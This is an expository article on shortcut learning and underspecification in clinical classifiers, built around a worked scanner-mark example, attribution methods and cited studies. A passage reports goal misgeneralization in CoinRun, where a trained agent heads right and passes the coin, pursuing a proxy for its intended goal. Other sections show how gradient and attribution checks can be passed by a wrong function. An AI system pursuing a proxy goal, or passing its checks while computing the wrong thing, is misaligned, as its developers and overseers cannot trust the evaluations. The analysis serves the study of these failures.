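# Shortcut learning in clinical classifiers when signal and shortcut always coincide in the development data

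## The classifier, the clinical variable and the shortcut

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model predicts correctly on the data used to build and test it, but relies on a cue that is not dependably connected to what it was meant to detect. A program for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays may, for instance, respond to marks that one hospital's equipment leaves on the image. The error stays hidden as long as the cue and the disease occur together, and appears when the program is used on patients who have one without the other. In the extreme case, where the two coincide in every patient in the development data, a classifier can pass every test its developers run on those patients and still compute the wrong function.

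### What a clinical classifier is and how developers test it

A clinical classifier takes information about a patient, such as an X-ray, blood results or a health record, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have or develop a condition. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Clinicians use such models to decide, for example, whether to refer someone for further tests or to start treatment. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting this kind of research, reports at least 731 prediction-model studies on covid-19 alone in the first year of the pandemic.

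To build the scoring rule, developers gather past cases with the right answer for each (the label), and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its scores agree with the labels. A large model has enough parameters to memorise its training cases, so developers keep some cases back to check it on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image-reading networks with nearly seven million parameters and divided their data in the usual way. For two of their hospital systems, they put 70% of the patients in a training set and 10% in a tuning set, which they used to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The remaining 20% formed a test set that was not used in training. They split the data by patient, not by image. One of their sources held 112,120 images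 from only 30,805 people, so a split by image would have put images of the same person in both the training and test sets.

"Validation data" can mean the tuning set or the data for the final evaluation, so Collins and colleagues avoid the phrase. They reserve "development data" for the cases that train the model. Here it is more useful for the term to cover all the cases that developers use to train, tune and internally test the model, including the held-out test set. These cases all come from the same source, so a peculiarity of that source appears in all the parts. Internal validation means testing on the held-out set, and external validation means testing on patients from hospitals or periods that contributed no development data.

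Three of the four numbers usually used to report a classifier's performance depend on its threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags, specificity is the share of patients without it whom the classifier clears, and accuracy is the share of all patients it gets right. Accuracy also depends heavily on how common the disease is. Zech and colleagues set the threshold of one of their networks to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. Its specificity was then 24.7% and its accuracy 25.5%. The two were close because only about 1.2% of the test images showed pneumonia. Calling every image clear would have given an accuracy of about 99% and a sensitivity of zero.

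The fourth number, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The same network had an AUC of 0.750, so it gave the patient with the disease the higher score in three out of four such pairs.

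All four numbers compare a model's outputs with the labels. How the model arrived at an output does not enter into any of them.

### A severity score and a scanner mark

In an invented example, a score v from 0 to 1 measures how severe the changes in a patient's lungs are, and a patient has the disease when v exceeds 0.5. This score is the clinical variable, or signal, meaning the medically relevant quantity that the classifier should use. The developers want the classifier to learn a target function that depends only on v, giving "disease" when v exceeds 0.5 and "no disease" otherwise.

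The hospital examines its sickest patients on a bedside scanner that leaves a mark in the corner of the image. Let s measure, again from 0 to 1, how strongly that mark shows. The mark has no effect on anyone's lungs. But suppose that in every development case it shows more strongly the sicker the patient is, so exactly that s = v. No real hospital is this tidy, and for the table below it would be enough that v and s always fall on the same side of 0.5. The classifier receives both numbers. (A real one would receive pixels, from which it could compute both.)

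With 1,000 development patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the cases fall out like this:

| | Mark weak or absent (s ≤ 0.5) | Mark strong (s > 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity high (v > 0.5)** | Discordant, has the disease: 0 patients | Concordant, has the disease: 200 patients |
| **Severity low (v ≤ 0.5)** | Concordant, no disease: 800 patients | Discordant, no disease: 0 patients |

A patient is a concordant case if v and s agree and a discordant case if they disagree. The development data include both types of concordant case but no discordant cases.

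Patients who belong in the empty cells do exist. One is a seriously ill man who walks into the emergency department and has his X-ray on the ordinary machine (v = 0.8, s = 0.1). Another is a woman with healthy lungs and a broken hip, whom staff X-ray in bed because she cannot stand (v = 0.2, s = 0.9). A classifier that ignores severity and outputs "disease" whenever s is above 0.5 would misclassify both, even though it has 100% accuracy, sensitivity and specificity and an AUC of 1 on the 1,000 development patients. The correct rule gets the same results on those 1,000 patients, a situation that researchers call underspecification.

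Ordinary clinical practice can push patients into the concordant cells in at least four ways. One is image acquisition. If a study enrols its ill and healthy participants one group after the other, slow drift in the scanner's sensor can line up with the diagnosis. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* describes this risk even for studies with a single device. Treatment can also leave traces, as when a chest tube inserted to treat a collapsed lung shows up on the images that developers label "collapsed lung". Case mix matters too, because if one hospital sees far more pneumonia than another, anything in the image that identifies the hospital also predicts pneumonia. Finally, biological traits can be correlated with disease. A patient's sex can stand in for artery disease of the legs when one sex has the disease more often in the data, a case that *Shortcut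 learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* examines.

### What counts as shortcut learning

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularized the term "shortcut learning" in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real-world use. The idea is older, and they list earlier names for it, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's unintended movements.

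Their toy example resembles the scanner mark. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the link between position and object. This showed that it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. At least three rules would have solved the original task, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and tests on pictures of the original kind could not have shown which one the network used.

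Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in nested sets. Some rules fit the training cases, and some of those also fit held-out cases from the same source. Only some of these still work when the data change in a systematic way, and the intended rule is among them. A shortcut fits the training and held-out cases but fails on the changed data. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended rule depends on who is judging. In the toy case, people happen to agree on shape.

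Medical authors often use "shortcut" for the cue instead of the rule. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for finding shortcuts in medical-imaging models, describes shortcuts as non-causal signals, irrelevant to the task, that are predictive in the training data but unstable when the data shift. That usage is more convenient for the running example, where the shortcut is the cue s. Shortcut learning has happened when training produces a model that relies on s, meaning that changing s alone would change the output.

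The terms "irrelevant" and "unstable" both need some care. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, distinguish artefacts with no bearing on the task, such as a scanner's watermark, from artefacts that have a medical meaning but no causal influence on the outcome, such as the ink marks dermatologists draw on skin. An ink mark carries information because it records a doctor's judgment that the spot was worth marking. Zech and colleagues point out that a model which exploits common medical practice may generalise well to other hospitals and still be of little clinical use. For example, doctors everywhere put chest tubes into patients with collapsed lungs, so a model that detects the tube could perform well across many hospitals while missing new arrivals who have no tube yet and still need a diagnosis. The failure would therefore appear among discordant patients,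 who may be in a neighbouring hospital or in the same hospital an hour earlier in their stay.

### Four neighbouring problems

Data leakage, in the usual narrow sense, means that information that would not be available at the time of prediction has got into training or testing. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticised a model by Ye and colleagues that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year, with an AUC of 0.870. Five of its six most important inputs were drugs for high blood pressure, so the model may well have been picking out people who already had the condition but had no recorded diagnosis. The scanner mark is not leakage in this narrow sense, because it is on the image when the doctor needs an answer and nothing has crossed from the test set into the training set.

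The border between leakage and shortcut learning is not sharp. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. Its eight types include biased sampling of the test set, which earlier work had not counted as leakage, and its examples include the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues. By that definition, many shortcuts are leakage. The narrow sense is still worth keeping, because a developer who has checked the split and the timing of every input has dealt with narrow leakage but not with the scanner mark.

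When a label is flawed, the model predicts it well, but it is the wrong thing to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used program for finding patients with complex health needs. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than how ill the patient was. Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on White patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In the running example the labels are correct, because everyone with v above 0.5 has the disease and is labelled as having it. Testing the model on a few hundred discordant patients with correct labels would therefore expose the scanner-mark rule, but the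 cost model would still appear to perform well on any number of further patients labelled by cost.

In statistics, confounding occurs when a third factor influences both a supposed cause and the outcome, so that the two move together and the cause's effect is hard to estimate. For example, patients who have bedside X-rays probably fare worse than others, but hospitals order these X-rays for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so severity leads to both the X-ray and the bad outcome. To find out whether the X-rays themselves do harm, a statistician would compare patients of equal severity. That comparison is impossible in the running example, because no two development patients have the same severity but different marks. Machine learning writers have borrowed the term, and *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) applies it to variables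 that influence both a model's inputs and its labels. Severity does this in the running example, which explains how the mark came to predict the disease. This confounding doesn't establish that a trained model relies on the mark, since the model may use v instead. A model can also take a shortcut when there is no third factor, as with the chest tube, which is there because of the collapsed lung itself.

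Confusing shortcut learning with overfitting does the most damage, because developers routinely guard against overfitting and may assume that the same defence covers shortcuts. An overfitted model has learned accidents of its training cases and does worse on held-out cases from the same source. Zech and colleagues note that their pneumonia networks would have overfitted if trained indefinitely, and would then have failed on new patients from the same hospitals as well as on patients from elsewhere. They prevented this in the standard way, by stopping training once performance on the tuning set no longer improved. That check does not stop a model from relying on the scanner mark, because the mark coincides with the disease in the tuning and test sets just as it does in the training set. A rule that uses only the mark scores 100% on all three.

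## Why the development data cannot tell signal from shortcut

The scanner-mark rule ties with the correct rule on all 1,000 development patients, and no score computed from those patients can break the tie. The argument runs as follows:

1. A label constrains the model only at the input it belongs to. If a patient with v = 0.8 and s = 0.8 has the disease, that settles the right answer for this input and for no other. A trained model does give answers elsewhere, but they come from the form of the model and the training procedure, not from the label.
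2. Only concordant inputs occur in the development data.
3. Several different rules give the right answer on every concordant input.
4. Any performance score computed from these data compares outputs with labels on concordant inputs, so it comes out the same for all of those rules.

### The rules that fit

The rules are easiest to count if both inputs are binary, with v = 1 for high severity and s = 1 for a strong mark. The two types of concordant patient fix two of the classifier's answers, "disease" when both inputs are 1 and "no disease" when both are 0. The other two combinations never occur in the development data, so either answer is possible for each, which leaves four possible rules. A classifier can use v alone, use s alone, require both to be 1, or require at least one to be 1.

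They give different answers for the two patients from the empty cells, the seriously ill man without a mark and the woman with healthy lungs and a strong mark. They also give different answers at a second hospital, which has 300 sick patients and 700 well ones. This hospital uses its bedside scanner for other reasons, so the mark appears in 40% of the sick (120 people) and 20% of the well (140 people).

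| "Disease" when | Ill man, no mark | Well woman, mark | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | Disease | No disease | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| s = 1 | No disease | Disease | 40% | 80% | 68% |
| v = 1 and s = 1 | No disease | No disease | 40% | 100% | 82% |
| v = 1 or s = 1 | Disease | Disease | 100% | 80% | 86% |

All four rules scored 100% on every measure at the first hospital. At the second, the rule that uses only the mark missed 180 sick patients and raised 140 false alarms. Its accuracy was 68%, lower than the 70% that labelling every patient healthy would achieve.

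With graded inputs, infinitely many rules fit the development data. A rule can output "disease" when a weighted average of v and s exceeds 0.5. It fits perfectly whether the weight is all on severity, all on the mark or split between them, because v and s are equal in every development case and their average is therefore the same number. Some wrong rules also have the same input gradients as the correct rule at every development case.

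### Why the usual internal checks inherit the problem

A test set held out at random also has no discordant patients. In cross-validation, developers divide the data into, say, five parts and train five times, each time testing on the part they left out. This tests every patient, but all of them are still concordant. Collecting another 10,000 patients in whom signal and shortcut coincide would make the performance estimate more precise, but it would not rule out any of the rules that fit the data.

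Checking calibration on the development data fails for the same reason. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the patients to whom it assigns a 70% risk have the disease. Suppose the mark-only rule assigns a risk of 100% to marked patients and 0% to the rest. It is then perfectly calibrated at the first hospital. At the second, only 120 of the 260 patients assigned a 100% risk are ill (46%), as are 180 of the 740 assigned a 0% risk (24%). Adjusting the risks on the development data beforehand would not have helped, because they already matched the outcomes there.

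In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) consider all functions whose average error on the source population is below some small value. Any two of these functions make nearly identical predictions on cases from that population, so neither training cases nor held-out cases from it can separate them.

They also tested training methods on data in which the signal and the shortcut always coincided. Each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, and the photograph was the intended signal. In training, a zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck. On new inputs that mixed digits and photographs freely, ordinary training did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, and neither did two methods designed to reduce reliance on misleading cues. Those two methods give extra weight to groups or cases on which a model does badly, but the training data contained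 no discordant cases to weight.

### Experiments with identically trained models

Real data seldom contain an exact tie, so experiments are needed to find out how often the choices that data leave open matter in practice. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this in working systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the training population. They usually trained the same system several times, changing only an arbitrary detail such as the random seed that sets some of the starting parameters. After checking that the copies scored about the same on the ordinary test set, they ran a stress test, which is an evaluation on data that differ from the development data in a chosen way. If the copies behave differently on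 the stress test, the development data did not determine that behaviour.

Across 50 copies of a standard photograph classifier, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them.

Their genetic example is mathematically the closest to s = v. Many genetic variants are so highly correlated that it is hard to tell from the data which of them affect a trait and which merely accompany it. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each using a different representative from every cluster of near-duplicate variants. The scores did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large research database. Their performance varied far more among participants classed as "non-British", and a score's rank in the first group was only weakly correlated with its rank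 in the second (0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Choosing the score that did best on the British test set would therefore have been close to choosing at random for the other group.

The evidence from medical images is mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease differed more in AUC on 287 images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the 3,712 images in the ordinary test set, and this was unlikely to be due to chance (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one, which is a real instance of the calibration problem in the two-hospital example. The evidence from ten copies of a skin-condition classifier is weaker. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall, but the variation looked larger than chance would produce in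 only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

In their kidney experiment, the time of a blood test is a cue much like the scanner mark, and it predicts disease because of how hospitals organise their work. The model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Kidney injury was about equally common at all times of day. But hospitals do most routine blood tests at night and in the morning, so a later test often means that staff are worried about the patient. Among records that included the key blood test, 5% to 6% of those from before noon were associated with kidney injury, compared with about 9% of those from after noon.

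D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model, using three network designs with five random seeds each. They then shifted the recorded times in the test data and removed blood tests outside a basic panel. Average performance fell only a little, but within each six-hour period, the gap between the best and worst versions grew from 1.1–1.2 points to 1.6–2.0 on a 100-point scale.

The difference is clearer in individual decisions. When the researchers moved early-morning records to the afternoon, two versions that differed only in their random seed withdrew 1,400 and 1,206 warnings, but they had only 423 withdrawals in common, matched by patient and time. These numbers are small compared with the roughly 333,000 early-morning blood tests in the test data, but which patients lost their warning depended largely on the seed.

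*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) concludes that, in medical imaging, if copies of one model can differ significantly from each other, a claim that one model outperforms another needs stronger evidence than the usual tests require.

### Underspecified and structural failure

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the model that does best on the development data has to use the misleading cue. Their example is dermatologists' ink marks, which may reflect information that the photograph doesn't contain, so a model that doesn't use the ink predicts less accurately on the development data. In an underspecified problem, a model can do just as well without the cue. The data in such a problem lack what statisticians call positivity, the condition that every relevant combination of values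 has some chance of occurring. The two empty cells in the scanner example violate this condition.

The scanner example is underspecified because severity alone gives a perfect score. It would become structural if the classifier had only an imprecise measurement of severity and the mark reflected a nurse's fuller assessment of the patient. Using the mark would then raise the development score, so developers who chose the rule with the higher score would choose the wrong one.

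Repairing a model by removing the cue lowers development performance in a structural problem but need not in an underspecified one. D'Amour and colleagues trained a version of the kidney model without the time of day. It scored 0.368, against 0.346 to 0.366 for the versions that had it, so the model did not need the recorded hour to do as well. However, the researchers could still recover the time of day from this version with 85% accuracy, because other inputs carry the same information.

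Disagreement between copies is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement does little to rule it out. If training favours the shortcut strongly enough, ten copies of the scanner classifier will all use the mark and give the same wrong answer for each discordant patient. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative because changing the seed samples only a small part of the set of models that fit the data.

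### When the coincidence is only nearly perfect

The second step of the argument, that only concordant inputs occur, is the easiest to doubt. The hospital could have discordant patients even though none appeared among the 1,000 sampled. If a fraction p of its patients are discordant, the chance of drawing 1,000 without meeting one is (1 − p)^1000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or about 0.3%. Only 200 of the patients are sick, so the bound for them is looser, and up to about 1.5% of them might have no mark.

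These bounds hold only for the population from which the 1,000 patients were randomly drawn. At the second hospital, 32% of patients were discordant, and no number of concordant patients at the first hospital could have ruled that out.

Suppose instead that five of the 1,000 development patients are discordant. The correct rule then gets all 1,000 right and the mark-only rule gets 995, which breaks the tie. In principle, a single correctly labelled discordant patient is enough to reject the mark-only rule. Lee and colleagues, who train rival models to expose their disagreements, found that one well-chosen label could be enough to identify the better model in the digit-and-photograph task.

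Ordinary development makes much poorer use of such cases. A random 20% test set has about a one in three chance of containing none of the five (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If 1% of the labels are wrong, five contrary cases look like labelling errors. A large network can also memorise the five and still use the mark for all the others.

Signal and shortcut can also coincide outside medicine. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the program generally ran past it to the end, across random seeds. *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, reports that the program got the moved coin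 in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

Experiments with the game also give some idea of how many discordant cases training needs. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), programs trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

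Other games needed a larger share of training levels that separate the intended target from its stand-in. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this share in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Standard training kept producing programs that pursued the stand-in until the share reached about 1% in one maze game and about 10% in two others. They also proved that a program that pursues the stand-in can still count as near-optimal if the share is no larger than the shortfall from a perfect score that training tolerates.

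If five patients in 1,000 are discordant, a classifier that follows the mark-only rule is 99.5% accurate, and a developer who would be content with 99% has no reason to reject it. The thresholds of 1%, 2% and 10% come from particular games and training methods, so a hospital cannot use them to set a safe number of discordant patients to collect.

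## A wrong function with correct values and correct gradients

No performance score can separate severity from the mark on the development patients, so a developer might instead examine how the classifier's score responds to each input. The usual tool is the input gradient, which gives how fast the score changes for a particular patient when each input alone changes slightly. (Training uses a different gradient, which describes how the model's error changes with its parameters.) The developer can then check whether the score responds to v and not to s for every development patient. The mark-only rule fails this check. But passing it does not show that the classifier has learned the target function, because some functions pass on every development patient and still follow the mark whenever the mark clearly disagrees with severity.

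### Degrees of agreement with the target

Let the target function be the score t = v, with "disease" above 0.5 as before. Each possible patient is then a point in a square, with v on one axis and s on the other, and all development patients lie on the diagonal line v = s. To give the developer every advantage, suppose that the labels report the exact severity score instead of a yes or no, and that there is a patient at every point on the line. A smooth classifier can agree with the target to a greater or lesser degree:

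1. It gives the right values on the line.
2. It also has the right slope along the line, so its score rises at the right rate when v and s rise together.
3. It also has the right full gradient on the line, so it responds correctly when either input changes slightly on its own.
4. It gives the right values in a strip around the line, where v and s differ a little.
5. It gives the right values everywhere in the square.

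To fit these labels perfectly, a classifier only needs the right values on the line, which also give it the right slope along the line. If both inputs rise by the same small amount, the target score rises by that amount too, so the two components of the classifier's gradient must add up to 1. The labels don't determine how that total is split between the components. The target's gradient is (1, 0), with the whole response on severity, but (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) also add up to 1. Ordinary yes-or-no labels constrain the classifier even less, because they only determine which side of 0.5 a score should fall on.

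The mark-only score f = s has the right values on the line and the right slope along it. Its gradient is (0, 1), so a developer who computes the full gradient for one development patient will see that the score responds only to the mark.

This check is conclusive for a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so if the gradient is (1, 0) and the values on the line are right, the model computes v at every point in the square. A neural network's gradient can differ between patients, so a correct gradient on the line is much weaker evidence of how the network scores patients off the line.

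### Building the function

Write u = s − v for the amount by which the mark exceeds severity, and consider the classifier

f(v, s) = v + u³ / (u² + 0.01).

The formula is easier to read as a weighted average of the two inputs, f = (1 − w)v + ws, where the mark has weight w = u² / (u² + 0.01). This weight is zero when the inputs agree, 50% when they differ by 0.1, and 98.5% when they differ by 0.8. The classifier therefore uses severity when the two inputs agree and relies more on the mark as they diverge.

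On the line, u = 0, so the second term vanishes and f = v. For the gradient, call the second term g(u). Its derivative is

g′(u) = u²(u² + 0.03) / (u² + 0.01)².

Raising s raises u by the same amount, and raising v lowers u by the same amount, so the gradient of f is (1 − g′(u), g′(u)). On the line, u = 0 and g′(0) = 0, so the gradient is (1, 0), the same as the target's. The table compares the two functions on and off the line.

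| Patient | v | s | Target score | Score from f | Gradient of f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, strong mark | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | (1, 0) |
| Well, weak mark | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (1, 0) |
| Sick, slightly stronger mark | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.91 | (0.48, 0.52) |
| Sick, weak mark | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.112 | (−0.015, 1.015) |
| Well, strong mark | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.888 | (−0.015, 1.015) |

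The sick patient with a weak mark scores 0.112, well below the threshold, and the well patient with a strong mark scores 0.888. The function also misclassifies the two patients from the empty cells. The seriously ill man who walked into the emergency department (v = 0.8, s = 0.1) scores 0.114, and the woman with the broken hip (v = 0.2, s = 0.9) scores 0.886.

Rearranging the formula gives f = s − 0.01u / (u² + 0.01). The correction subtracted from s never exceeds 0.05 in size, so f stays within 0.05 of the mark-only score everywhere. But the correction is steep near the line, and on the line it exactly cancels the response to the mark and replaces it with a response to severity. The gradient of f is therefore (1, 0) for every development patient.

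At (0.9, 0.1) the gradient is (−0.015, 1.015), which shows the model's reliance on the shortcut. But a developer who had this patient and the correct label wouldn't need the gradient, because a score of 0.112 for someone with severe disease would already reveal the problem.

Small changes to the development cases do little better. Strengthening the mark by 0.05 for the patient at (0.9, 0.9) moves the score from 0.90 to 0.91, and a change half as large moves it by only 0.0015. A developer who recomputed the gradient after the larger change would find that the response to the mark is already 0.52. But that depends on the constant 0.01 in the formula, which sets the width of the region where the function appears to behave well. If the constant is 0.1, the response to the mark after the same change is only 0.07, and the sick patient with the weak mark still gets a score of 0.21.

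A classifier can also be exactly right whenever the two inputs are close. For example, it could return v when they differ by less than 0.1 and shift smoothly to s beyond that. No change smaller than 0.1 to a development case would then reveal an error in its scores or gradients. These functions are built by hand to show what can pass the checks, and they don't show whether training would produce one.

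### Four ways of explaining one prediction

An attribution method assigns each input a share of a prediction. Many of these methods compare the patient with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For images, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the integrated gradients method, suggests a black image. The function f correctly gives the patient at (0.9, 0.9) a score of 0.9. If the baseline is (0, 0), where f gives 0, these methods divide 0.9 between severity and the mark.

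The simplest method multiplies each input by its gradient. The gradient for this patient is (1, 0), so severity gets an attribution of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the mark gets 0.9 × 0 = 0.

Integrated gradients use the gradient along a whole path. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the patient, averages the gradient over the journey, and multiplies each input's average by the total change in that input. As a formula, with x for the patient and x′ for the baseline, the share of input i is

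(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The points on the path here are (0.9α, 0.9α), which all lie on the line v = s. The gradient is (1, 0) at each of them, so severity again gets 0.9 and the mark gets 0. The shares add up to the difference between the patient's score and the baseline score, a property called completeness.

Occlusion replaces one input with its baseline value and measures how far the score falls. Setting the mark to 0 gives f(0.9, 0) = 0.011, a fall of 0.889. Setting severity to 0 gives f(0, 0.9) = 0.889, a fall of 0.011.

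Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint cost among the players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the calculation as adding the inputs one at a time in random order and crediting each with the change it makes on average. In the version they call baseline Shapley, an input that has yet to be added takes its baseline value. Two inputs have only two possible orders:

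- If severity comes first, the score goes from 0 to 0.011 and then, with the mark, to 0.9. Severity earns 0.011 and the mark 0.889.
- If the mark comes first, the score goes from 0 to 0.889 and then to 0.9. The mark earns 0.889 and severity 0.011.

Both orders give the same split, so the averages are 0.011 for severity and 0.889 for the mark.

| Method | Where it evaluates the model | Share of severity | Share of the mark |
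|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | At the patient | 0.9 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | On the line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Occlusion | At (0.9, 0.9), (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) | 0.011 | 0.889 |
| Baseline Shapley | At the same three points and (0, 0) | 0.011 | 0.889 |

The methods disagree because they evaluate the model in different places. Integrated gradients evaluates it on the line, where f has the same values and gradients as the target, so it must return exactly what it would for a classifier that used only severity. Occlusion and baseline Shapley separate the two features by evaluating the model at (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). These points are in effect two artificial discordant patients, and the model's scores for them follow the mark.

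The baseline matters as much as the method, so neither method is safe or unsafe in itself. If the baseline for integrated gradients is (0.9, 0), which has the same severity but no mark, the path leaves the line and the mark gets 0.889. If the baseline for Shapley values is a very similar patient at (0.85, 0.85), the two points off the line are so close to it that severity gets 0.04 of the 0.05 difference and the mark gets only 0.01.

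Using development patients as baselines doesn't help integrated gradients in this example, because the straight path between any two of them stays on the line. Real images do not lie along a straight line, so a path from a black image to an X-ray will usually pass through images unlike any in the development data. Integrated gradients may then detect a shortcut, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Some versions of the Shapley value are designed to avoid artificial patients. Conditional Shapley averages the model's score over the patients in the data who match on the inputs already added, instead of giving absent inputs their baseline values. In the scanner example, every development patient with either v = 0.9 or s = 0.9 has both, and a score of 0.9. Whichever input is added first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders splits it evenly. If the mean score of the development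 patients is 0.3, severity and the mark each get half of the remaining 0.6. The target function, the mark-only score and f all get the same explanation, because conditional Shapley uses only the function's values on the line.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that the even split can arise without a perfect tie. If none of a patient's input values occurs elsewhere in the data, conditional Shapley gives all inputs equal shares, whatever the function. In their small example, the function is y², which does not depend on x, but in a rare case where both equal 5, x and y each get a share of 11.25. In a linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten inputs had no effect on the output, but conditional Shapley still gave them non-zero shares, whereas baseline Shapley gave them zero.

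*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that sharing credit among correlated inputs may be desirable for detecting whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through other inputs correlated with it. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the conditional approach for exploring relationships in the data. To explain the model itself, it recommends the marginal approach, which fills in absent inputs ignoring their correlation with the other inputs.

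To explain the model and find out whether it relies on the scanner mark, a developer has to evaluate it on combinations that the development data lack. Training never constrained the model's output on these combinations, so the output means little when the combination cannot occur, such as an adult's age with a newborn's weight. But a patient can be sick without having had a bedside scan, and the developer needs to check the model's output in that case because training did not determine it.

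### The general form

The function f is one member of a large family. Take any smooth function h(v, s) and form

t + (s − v)² × h(v, s).

With u = s − v, the added term u²h is zero on the line, where u = 0. By the product rule, its gradient is 2uh times (−1, 1) plus u² times the gradient of h, which is also zero there. Every function of this form therefore has the target's values and gradients on the line, whatever values h takes. Conversely, any smooth function that matches the target's values and gradients on the line can be written in this form.

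Without the gradient check, the candidates are all functions of the form t + (s − v) × h. The mark-only score is the case h = 1. Requiring the right gradient changes the form to t + (s − v)² × h, which rules out the mark-only score but leaves infinitely many wrong functions.

Even the simple choice h = s − v gives a wrong function, v + (s − v)³. It scores the sick patient with the weak mark at 0.388 and the well patient with the strong mark at 0.612, both on the wrong side of the threshold.

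A factor of (s − v)³ also gives the right second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes, and each further power matches another order. The cubic function and f both contain such a factor, so a developer who computed second derivatives for the development patients would find no fault with either. A wrong function can even match every derivative of every order. The function v + u × exp(−0.01/u²), with the second term set to zero on the line, does so, and its score at (0.9, 0.1) is still 0.112.

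It would help to limit how quickly the model's response to the mark can change. Suppose the developer knew that this response changes by at most L per unit change in s. The response is zero at (0.9, 0.9), so the score at (0.9, 0.1) could differ from 0.9 by at most L × 0.8² / 2 = 0.32L. To guarantee that this patient's score stays above 0.5, L would have to be less than 1.25. The response of f to the mark rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to 0.1, an average rate of 10, so a bound of 1.25 would be a strong restriction. It would also have to hold for patients off the line as well as on it.

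Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, found the same need for smoothness in a training method meant to prevent shortcuts. An expert marks the irrelevant parts of each training case, and training penalises any gradient on those parts. In their two-input demonstration, the fitted network's decision boundary barely responded to the irrelevant input at any training point. But the boundary curved over the whole range of inputs, so the irrelevant input still affected the classification. Strong smoothing straightened the boundary.

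They also proved a version of this for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Even when the gradient on the irrelevant input is exactly zero at every training point, moving that input changes the output by at least an amount proportional to the move. Only strong smoothing makes this amount small, but smoothing can also prevent the model from fitting the relevant input well.

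Their alternative is to change the irrelevant input during training and require the model to still give the right answer. This constrains the function's values in a strip around the line instead of its gradient on the line. How far the protection extends depends on how much of the input's range the changes cover.

### Equal predictions, different sensitivity

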